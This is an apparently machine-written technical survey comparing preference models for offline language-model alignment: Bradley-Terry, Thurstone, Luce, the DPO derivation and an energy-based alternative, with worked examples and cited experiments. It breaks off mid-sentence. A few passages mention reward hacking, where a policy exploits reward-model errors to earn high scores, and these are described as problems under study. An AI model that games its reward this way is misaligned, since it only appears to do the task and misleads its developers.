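# Choosing the preference model for offline language model alignment: Bradley-Terry, energy-based and other models

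## Pairwise data, rewards and direct preference optimization

Offline alignment methods train a language model on a fixed set of comparisons between responses. For each prompt, a person or a machine has marked one of two responses as better, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like that one. In online methods, the model writes new responses throughout training, and a scorer grades them.

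A comparison records only which response won. To learn from it, an offline method needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that one response wins against another, or against all others. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from the statistics of ranking and is closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used it to build the best-known offline method, DPO. Other researchers have since proposed an energy-based model, models that don't score responses individually, and changes to the Bradley-Terry model's curve, margin or labels. They disagree about which a developer should choose.

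In 2026 developers typically use offline preference training after supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) and before reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this order in the open model families Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. But the developers of the model in *Thomson* (2026) dropped the supervised stage, because it eroded the model's general abilities faster than DPO did, and used two rounds of DPO to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the developers chose online training against a learned scorer instead of DPO, so that the scores would apply to the model's own current outputs.

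### What a preference dataset contains

A preference dataset is a list of triples, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues trained on in 2023, has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two machine-written responses and a label for the one a person preferred. Some newer datasets contain no human judgment. For 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, the developers took the chosen response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model of the same family, Qwen3-0.6B, so the label shows which model wrote each response.

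Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of grades: a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident which of two answers is more accurate or safer. The choice of pairs limits what a model can learn from them. Zhao notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn about format and refusals but little about subtle truthfulness. If the two responses are nearly alike, the labels become noisy and expensive.

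A pairwise label doesn't record how much better the winner was, or whether the same rater would make the same choice tomorrow. It also gives an optimizer nothing to differentiate. A preference model addresses both problems by assuming that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good the response is, and converting rewards into choice probabilities. We can then compute the probability of the observed choices under any set of rewards, and adjust the rewards to maximize this probability, which gives the maximum likelihood estimate.

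### Thurstone, Bradley-Terry and Luce

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927. In Thurstone's account a person perceives the quality of each item with some random error and prefers whichever item seems better at that moment. If the errors are Gaussian, the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and one unit of reward equals the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. A close contest gives a probability near one half, and a wide gap gives one near 1.

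The Bradley-Terry model replaces the Gaussian curve with the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

The Bradley-Terry model has simpler arithmetic than Thurstone's. The odds of A beating B are $e^{r_A - r_B}$, so raising A's reward by $\ln 2$ doubles the odds whatever the starting point. Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 in a study of chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It also follows from Thurstone's account if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which arises when a sensation reflects the strongest of many stimuli rather than their average. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) notes that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

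Both formulas deal with two options. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for any number. Luce's Choice Axiom says that the relative odds of picking one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Let $T$ be the full set of items, $S$ a smaller set taken from it, and $p_S(i)$ the probability of choosing $i$ from $S$. The axiom then reads

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

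Now give each item a strength proportional to $p_T(i)$, and write that strength as $e^{r_i}$. The constant of proportionality appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it drops out and leaves

$$p_S(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{r_k}}.$$

Economists call this rule the multinomial logit model (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*). If $S$ contains only A and B, the sum has two terms and Luce's rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

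The Plackett-Luce model extends the rule to complete rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best item by Luce's rule, sets it aside, picks the best of those remaining, and so on. For $K$ responses in the order $\tau(1), \dots, \tau(K)$, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(\tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_{\tau(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{\tau(j)}}}.$$

With two responses, the last factor equals 1 and the first is the Bradley-Terry formula. The extension needs a further assumption. In *A new axiomatization of Luce’s model of choice and ranking*, Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen derive the Plackett-Luce family from the Choice Axiom and a second postulate of Luce's about how people rank.

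DPO depends on the fact that, in all of these models, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability. Only the differences between rewards matter (in Luce's formula, the ratios of their exponentials), so comparisons cannot determine a reward's absolute value.

### Reward maximization with a penalty for change

Before DPO, developers used preference data in two steps, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first trained a reward model, a network that outputs a score for a response, by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss

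$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. They then trained the language model to earn a high score. In this second step the language model goes by the name of policy, and its role is that of a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses.

Chasing the score alone works badly. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it trained, and an unrestrained policy drifts towards strange responses that score well by mistake, or collapses onto a handful of answers. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the language model from which training starts:

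$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write $\rho(x,y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the number of times likelier the policy makes a response than the reference model does. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \rho(x,y).$$

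The KL divergence is the average of $\log \rho$ over the responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. With a large $\beta$, the best policy stays close to the reference model, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it concentrates on the responses with the highest reward.

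This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Let $\rho^*$ be the ratio $\rho$ for the policy $\pi^*$. Taking logarithms of the definition gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and one can substitute this for the reward in the objective. The reference terms cancel, and the objective becomes

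$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is at most zero, with equality only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled to sum to one.

The optimal policy is hard to compute from the formula because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and the number of possible token sequences is unlimited. Developers therefore approximated the policy with reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), which required sampling from the language model throughout training.

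### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by using the solution backwards. Where earlier work went from a reward to its optimal policy, they wrote the reward in terms of the policy, through the ratio $\rho^*$ of the optimal policy's probability to the reference model's:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome constant is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses. Subtraction removes it:

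$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho^*(x,y_l).$$

Two steps remain. Put this difference into the logistic function, which gives the probability of the observed choice, and replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Maximum likelihood then means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

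where $\rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Both probabilities in that ratio are ones that a language model can compute for a given text. Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling.

The cancellation requires that both responses answer the same prompt and that the preference model depend only on reward differences. Thurstone's formula also depends only on reward differences, so replacing $\sigma$ with $\Phi$ would give a working loss. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a Plackett-Luce version, in which the constant cancels from every factor of the ranking formula.

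The preference model controls how strongly each pair affects the policy. Each DPO training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on this update is the probability, under the current policy's implied rewards, that the rejected response would be preferred. A pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore has almost no effect, while one it ranks incorrectly has a large effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they trained it with a simpler loss that omits this weight.

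The original DPO experiments used models of up to six billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. The derivation has stayed relevant longer than these results. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows that several later methods keep the same difference of log-ratios and change only the function applied to it.

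### The condition that DPO must meet

The quantity that DPO compares between responses is the log-ratio reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It is the reward that the policy implies by having moved away from the reference model. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reward behind people's choices, then the policy is optimal exactly when

$$r_\theta(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + C(x) \quad \text{for every response } y.$$

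*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this slope-1 linearity because, for any one prompt, a plot of the log-ratio reward against the true reward must be a straight line of slope 1. The constant $C(x)$, which equals $-\beta \log Z(x)$, can differ between prompts without harm, because adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the choice probabilities nor the optimal policy.

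Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing rewards in this form loses no generality. If rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt are grouped together, and the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, then each group has exactly one member that can be written as a log-ratio. The theorem guarantees that a policy meeting the condition exists. It does not guarantee that minimizing the loss on a particular dataset leads to that policy, because the condition covers every response and a dataset compares only a few.

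### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their true rewards are $\ln 4$, 0 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Optimal policy | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | 0.80 | ln 1.6 ≈ 0.470 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | ln 0.4 ≈ −0.916 |
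| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | ln 0.4 ≈ −0.916 |

The optimal policy is proportional to the reference probability times $e^r$, where $e^r$ is 4 for A and 1 for the others. The products are 2, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing them by their sum, $Z = 2.5$, gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08. Each log-ratio reward in the last column is the true reward minus $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.916$, so the condition holds with $C \approx -0.916$.

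In this example, the unchanged reference model earns an average reward of 0.693 with no penalty. Always answering A earns 1.386 but incurs a KL divergence penalty of 0.693, so the net result is the same. The optimal policy earns 1.109 with a penalty of 0.193, for a net of 0.916.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B with probability $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. Thurstone's formula gives the same probability for a reward gap of 0.84 in its own units. Under Luce's rule, when all three responses are on offer, people choose A two thirds of the time and B and C one sixth of the time each. The Plackett-Luce model also gives a probability of 0.8 that A ranks above B, because this happens in the rankings ABC, ACB and CAB, whose probabilities of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/15 add up to 0.8.

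A also has probability 0.8 under the optimal policy, but this is a coincidence. The preference probability is how often people prefer A to B, while the policy probability is how often the model should write A. If the reference probabilities of A, B and C were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, people would still prefer A to B 80% of the time, but the optimal policy would write A only half the time.

When DPO trains a policy on many comparisons of A with B, of which A wins 80%, the policy starts equal to the reference model, so both log-ratio rewards are zero and the predicted probability that A wins is one half. Training widens the gap between the two rewards until it reaches $\ln 4$. At that gap the gradients from the two kinds of pairs cancel, because the pairs that A wins make up 0.8 of the data with a weight of 0.2 each, and the pairs that B wins make up 0.2 with a weight of 0.8 each.

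### Where the positions part

In that training run, the comparisons fixed the ratio between the probabilities of A and B but did not constrain the probability of C. Hong and colleagues argue that this fault is general, because the DPO loss may have several minimizers, only one of which meets the condition. They propose an energy-based model that gives the probability that a response is preferred to every other possible response. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this model's maximum likelihood estimate is always unique. Defenders of the Bradley-Terry model can reply that the remedy is to compare more responses. Which side is right depends on how much of the space of possible responses real comparisons cover.

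Another objection is that there may be no true reward to recover. Raheja and Pochhi point to cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and to annotators who want different things. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce a cycle. If cycles are common in the data, a developer has reason to model pairs of responses directly instead of using a reward. The developer loses little by using a reward if cycles are rare or come from careless labelling.

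Labels can cause problems even when a reward exists. If A wins every recorded comparison with B, the Bradley-Terry likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their rewards grows, so no finite gap maximizes it. Some proposed changes to the curve, the margin or the labels are meant to prevent this, and others are meant to limit the effect of wrong labels.

Hong and colleagues report that their training loss, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), consistently beats DPO on open benchmarks. But EPA also trains on extra rejected responses taken from other prompts, so a higher score could come from the preference model, the additional examples, or both.

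## The case for keeping the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model takes little compute to fit and needs only one label per pair, and statisticians have studied it for more than seventy years. Sun, Shen and Ton give the fullest defence of it in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), published in 2025 as *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. They prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can recover the true reward. But they also argue that a reward model doesn't need to recover the true reward to do its job, and they offer a simpler classifier that often performs better than the Bradley-Terry model.

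### One label per pair

Suppose a developer describes each response by a list of numbers $\Psi(x,y)$ and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them, $r = w^\top \Psi(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry probability of the observed choice is then

$$\sigma\big(w^\top(\Psi(x,y_w) - \Psi(x,y_l))\big),$$

which is ordinary logistic regression with the difference between the two lists as its input. The loss is convex in the weights, so an optimizer cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. A. Springall proposed this version in 1973. In work on language models the list is usually an embedding, a vector that a language model computes from a text, and a neural network often replaces the weighted sum.

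Regression makes the Bradley-Terry model usable on sparse data. In a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models, the classical Bradley-Terry model gives each language model its own score. Sun and colleagues describe one arena with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ labels, while estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. A regression instead gives similar rewards to responses with similar embeddings, so a label on one pair also carries information about others, and the fitted function can score responses that nobody has compared.

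The Bradley-Terry model also doesn't require any individual annotator to be inconsistent. Sun and colleagues treat the random errors in Thurstone's model as fixed personal biases, and attribute the randomness to which annotator sees the pair.

The Bradley-Terry model takes little computation to train. In one set of experiments, with the embeddings already computed, each training run took less than half an hour on one processor core. The model also has a large statistical literature. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) draws on work about sparse comparisons, prior distributions and faster fitting algorithms.

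### How fast the estimate converges

Before Sun and colleagues, the theory of the model did not cover a neural network that scores both responses in a pair. They prove a bound for networks that read a fixed embedding. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons, $d$ the dimension of the embedding, $s$ the smoothness of the true reward as a function of the embedding, and $a$ a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when near-certain choices are rarer. The error in the predicted preference probabilities is then, up to a constant, a logarithmic factor and the depth of the network, at most

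$$n^{-\frac{(1+a)s}{(1+a)s+d}}.$$

The error measure is a KL divergence with a cap, so one overconfident prediction can't make it infinite. The theorem assumes that training gets close to the best network available.

Since the bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, the estimated reward differences converge to the true ones over most of the embedding space. But convergence is extremely slow when $d$ is large. With $s = 2$, $a = 1$ and an embedding of 2,000 dimensions, the exponent is about −0.002, and halving this term would take roughly $10^{150}$ times as many comparisons. Real reward models learn far faster, presumably because the reward depends on a small part of what the embedding encodes. The theorem therefore shows that the method is sound in principle, but developers cannot use it to estimate how many labels they need.

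Under the Bradley-Terry model, an error in a preference probability $p$ produces an error about $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large in the reward difference. This factor is 4 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 101 when $p$ is 0.99. Comparisons between responses of similar quality therefore give the most precise estimates of reward differences.

### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues then ask what a reward model is for. If its purpose is to identify good responses, it only has to rank them correctly. They call this property order consistency. A learned reward $\hat r$ has it if, for any two prompt-response pairs with different true rewards,

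$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

An equivalent condition is that $\hat r$ is a strictly increasing function of $r$. The function may stretch some gaps and compress others.

Developers can't observe the true order of responses, only labels that are sometimes wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator picks the better response with a probability that is one half when the responses are equally good and rises with the reward gap. Both the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's satisfy this. Under this assumption, the true order is the one that agrees with the most labels on average, so a developer can aim for agreement with the labels. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss does this, but it also estimates the probability of each choice, which may be harder.

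The paper also proves a lower bound on how often a model that agrees with the labels ranks responses correctly. This bound is useful only when the labels are almost perfect, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem. On average, no ranking can agree with the labels more often than the labels agree with the truth. If 5% of labels are wrong, the bound guarantees the correct order on at most about 11% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

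### The classifier

Sun and colleagues propose dropping the pairing. Their method labels each chosen response "win" and each rejected one "lose", and trains an ordinary binary classifier to predict the label from a single response. The log-odds of "win" serve as the reward. The Bradley-Terry loss needs a network that scores both responses and subtracts, but this method works with any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees.

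The classifier estimates how often a response beats a random opponent. In the previous section's example, A has reward $\ln 4$ and B and C have reward 0. If each response meets the other two equally often, A wins 80% of its comparisons, which gives log-odds of 1.39. B beats A 20% of the time and beats C 50% of the time, so it wins 35% overall, which gives log-odds of −0.62. The classifier correctly ranks A above B, but it estimates the gap between them as 2.01, when the true gap is 1.39.

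Even the classifier's ranking depends on how responses are paired. If A were compared only with a response whose reward is $\ln 16$, it would win 20% of the time, while B, compared only with C, would win half the time. The classifier would then rank B above A. Randomly pairing responses to the same prompt prevents this because they all face the same pool of opponents. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't need random pairing because it accounts for each opponent's strength.

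### More than 12,000 runs

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B), each with and without supervised fine-tuning, using the Harmless and Helpful parts of the Anthropic dataset. They replaced human annotators with existing open reward models, which they call golden. The simulated annotator picked the better response with probability $\sigma(k\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the size of the gap in golden reward between the two responses and $k$ sets the annotator's reliability. Six values of $k$ gave error rates from 5% to 38%. The training sets came in four sizes, from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

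The experiments compared three kinds of reward model: a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier with the same type of network, and a classifier made of decision trees (LightGBM). The more than 12,000 runs covered three ways of sampling responses and five random seeds. Each reward model picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and its score was the resulting improvement in golden reward.

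The classifiers did better overall. With the annotator's reliability fixed at $k = 1$, they consistently beat the Bradley-Terry network as the number of labels varied, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. The Bradley-Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The result under noise is surprising because $\sigma(k\,\Delta r)$ is the Bradley-Terry formula with every reward multiplied by $k$, so the Bradley-Terry network had the correct preference model and still performed worse. For a developer with a limited number of noisy labels, the correct formula therefore does not guarantee the best reward model. However, the experiment has two limits. Simulated annotators make none of the systematic mistakes that people make, such as favouring long answers whatever their quality. Picking the best of 500 responses also tests only the order of the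 scores, so it does not penalise a method that distorts the gaps between them.

Annotators normally compare two responses to one prompt, but neither the Bradley-Terry regression nor the classifier requires this. In the same experiments, reward models improved when Sun and colleagues paired responses to different prompts, most of all where responses to the same prompt were nearly alike. They attribute the improvement to wider quality gaps between responses to different prompts, which make labels more accurate. If rewards for a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $1/k$, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, rising to 84.3% if the variance is ten times larger.

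This is in tension with the corollary on precision, which favours close pairs. Pairs with wide gaps produce reliable labels and so help with the order, while close pairs give more information about the size of the gaps. A developer using DPO can't adopt the cross-prompt method directly, because the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels only between responses to the same prompt.

### When the order is enough

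Sun and colleagues tested reward models with best-of-N sampling, which is also a way to deploy them. The language model writes $N$ responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves the selection the same, so the argument for order consistency is sound here. It also extends to some training methods. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate the output of best-of-N sampling, and its objective depends on the ranking of the rewards but not on their size.

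By contrast, the objective behind DPO depends on the size of each reward gap, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. In the three-response example, doubling every reward keeps the order but raises the multiplier for A from 4 to 16. The products become 8, 0.3 and 0.2, so the probability of A rises from 0.80 to 0.94. Under the original rewards, this policy has an average reward of 1.305 and a KL penalty of 0.469. Its net score is 0.835, below the optimal policy's 0.916.

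A developer could undo the doubling by also doubling $\beta$, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters. But no single value of $\beta$ can correct a model that stretches some reward gaps more than others. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are $\ln 4$, $\ln 2$ and 0, and an order-consistent model scores them $\ln 8$, $\ln 2$ and 0. The gap between A and B has doubled and the gap between B and C has not changed, so doubling $\beta$ would correct the first gap but make the second too small.

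Gap sizes also affect how quickly reinforcement learning improves a policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the reward over the responses that a policy is likely to write. If this variance is low, the objective is nearly flat and training hardly changes the policy. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold fall in variance raises this minimum tenfold. They also prove that training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slow, even when training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly is fast.

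In the main experiment, an existing reward model served as the true reward. Five other reward models were trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a sixth was made by shrinking the gaps in the true reward while preserving its ranking. All six were put on the same scale, and each was used to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The sixth model ranked every pair correctly, but its rewards had a variance of only 0.111. The Bradley-Terry models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, with variances from 0.314 to 0.630. Training with the sixth model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

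Accuracy still matters when training runs longer. Razin and colleagues found that with an imperfect reward model, the true reward then levels off sooner and may fall, as the policy learns to exploit the model's errors. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

A reward model therefore only has to rank responses correctly for best-of-N sampling, but for KL-regularized training it also has to get the gaps between their rewards right. DPO has no separate reward model to adjust afterwards, so an error in a gap goes directly into the policy's probabilities. When its assumptions hold, the Bradley-Terry model estimates the gaps as well as the order, which is its advantage over the classifier.

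Hong and colleagues, who propose the energy-based alternative, make a similar distinction. They write that the Bradley-Terry model "performs adequately for the general purpose of training reward models", and their objection concerns the implicit reward in DPO.

### What a Bradley-Terry gap measures

Defending the Bradley-Terry model for DPO requires showing that its reward gaps are meaningful. A gap measures how reliably people choose one response over the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that a reliable preference is not necessarily an important one. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The model assigns both improvements about the same reward gap, although the second matters far more.

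Provably, no algorithm limited to comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always find the model that its developer would prefer, because these comparisons don't show how to trade an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another. Such trade-offs do occur. In one DPO run, the average loss on 100 validation examples fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

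Whitfill and Slocum also asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. They argue that the Bradley-Terry model implies a logistic distribution for these values, but the observed distribution had a sharper peak and thinner tails. They then trained one model on the payments and another with DPO. On new pairs, the first model's squared error in predicting payments was 56% smaller. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained on payments and then tested on them, but it does show that the reward gaps DPO learns are a poor guide to how much people say an improvement is worth.

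The objection is serious, but it applies to any method that learns from the same comparisons. It therefore supports collecting different labels rather than replacing Bradley-Terry with another preference model. Whitfill and Slocum also note that a single comparison isn't enough to estimate how often people would choose each response. This is true of a pair in isolation, but a regression pools evidence from many similar pairs, which answers this part of the objection.

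Order consistency also has limits. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses annotators who attend to only some features of a response and fall back on default habits for the rest. If no reward score fits the resulting choices, the fitted Bradley-Terry model can reverse the ranking annotators would give after careful thought. Even when the model fits exactly, as it does for a steady habit of choosing concise answers, the fitted reward will favour a concise answer over a better one whenever the habit outweighs the difference in quality.

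### Adding to the model instead of replacing it

Some researchers have kept the Bradley-Terry loss and added more information to the training. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Its model, SMORM, adds two small output layers to a language model. One layer gives a single score and trains on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other predicts ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and trains by minimizing squared error. Because both layers share the same language model, learning the attributes also changes the features that the single score uses.

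Zhang and colleagues tested this on prompts from a different source than the training data, using both PPO and best-of-N sampling, with a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. SMORM beat every baseline in both settings, including a plain Bradley-Terry model. With best-of-N sampling, averaging a Bradley-Terry model with a separately trained attribute model did worse than using the Bradley-Terry model alone, because the attribute model had too little data to be accurate. SMORM's single score worked about as well alone as the average of both outputs, so a developer needs attribute ratings for training but can ignore the attribute scores afterwards. The attribute layer also improved, and a 7-billion-parameter SMORM outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline with the same attribute data.

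Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, extend the model to judges that reason in text before they score a response. Their judge writes an assessment of one response and then faces a question such as "Is this response good?" The probability $p$ that it answers "Yes" is the strength of the response, so the reward is $\log p$ and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

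$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{p_w}{p_w + p_l}.$$

$p$ depends on the judge's reasoning, which varies between samples and isn't in the preference data, so the formula needs the average of $p$ over all the reasoning the judge might write. Feng and colleagues sample four pieces of reasoning per response and estimate the gradient from them. They weight each update by the estimated probability that the rejected response would win, the same kind of weight that DPO uses. Reasoning that makes "Yes" more likely becomes more probable when the response was chosen and less probable when it was rejected.

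Earlier reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with the human label and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues found that judges trained this way did substantially worse than a plain Bradley-Terry model that writes no reasoning. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, a judge of this type that compared two responses at once ranked 53.7% of test pairs of mathematical solutions correctly, barely above chance, while their own method ranked 85.4% correctly. They also ran ablations of their method on a smaller base model, Llama 3.2 3B.

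| Training method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Bradley-Terry with reasoning written beforehand | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| New method without the weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| New method | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

The weight comes directly from the Bradley-Terry likelihood, and without it the method does worse than the plain model on all three tasks, which is good evidence that the likelihood contributes to the result. The gain from adding reasoning is modest outside mathematics, at 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points, and the judge has to generate up to 1,000 tokens per response to get it. Accuracy on pairs measures only the order of the scores, so these results don't show whether the judge's reward gaps would suit KL-regularized training.

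## The case for an energy-based preference model

The optimal policy depends on the reward of every response a language model could write, including those no annotator has compared. Hong and colleagues therefore argue that a preference model for offline alignment should cover all possible responses at once, and they build one from an energy-based model. Such a model gives each item $y$ an energy $E(y)$, which is low for plausible items, and makes the item's probability proportional to $e^{-E(y)}$. Any function can serve as the energy. But Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that turning energies into probabilities requires a normalizing constant, a sum over all possible items that is usually impossible to compute.

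### The Infinite Preference Model

Hong and colleagues use minus the reward as the energy. This gives their Infinite Preference Model, in which the probability that people prefer response $y$ to every other possible response is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

The sum covers every sequence of tokens, however long and however unsuitable as an answer.

In the earlier three-response example, A has reward $\ln 4$ and B and C have reward 0. The exponentials are 4, 1 and 1, so A is the overall favourite with probability 4/6, and B and C with probability 1/6 each. Luce's rule gave the same shares, because the Infinite Preference Model is Luce's rule applied to every possible response. Under both the Infinite Preference Model and the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B 80% of the time. The two models differ in the observations a developer fits them to, which are wins over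 one rival for the Bradley-Terry model and wins over all rivals for the Infinite Preference Model.

If one annotator compared A with B and another independently compared A with C, A would win both contests with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The probability is slightly higher, 4/6, when one person considers all three responses together and A's win over both rivals is a single event.

Like the policy, $p(y \mid x)$ is a probability distribution over responses, and Bayes' rule connects the two. When $\beta$ is 1, multiplying the reference probabilities of A, B and C (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) by their preference probabilities gives 0.333, 0.050 and 0.033. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the optimal policy, which is 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. Korbak and colleagues used $p(y \mid x)$ in 2022 to show that KL-regularized training is a form of Bayesian inference with the reference model as the prior.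 Hong and colleagues believe they are the first to fit it to preference data.

The infinite sum can cause trouble. Suppose there were 1,000 more responses to the prompt, all with reward 0. A's probability would fall from 67% to 4/1,006, or 0.4%, and with infinitely many such responses it would be zero. Hong and colleagues prevent this with two assumptions:

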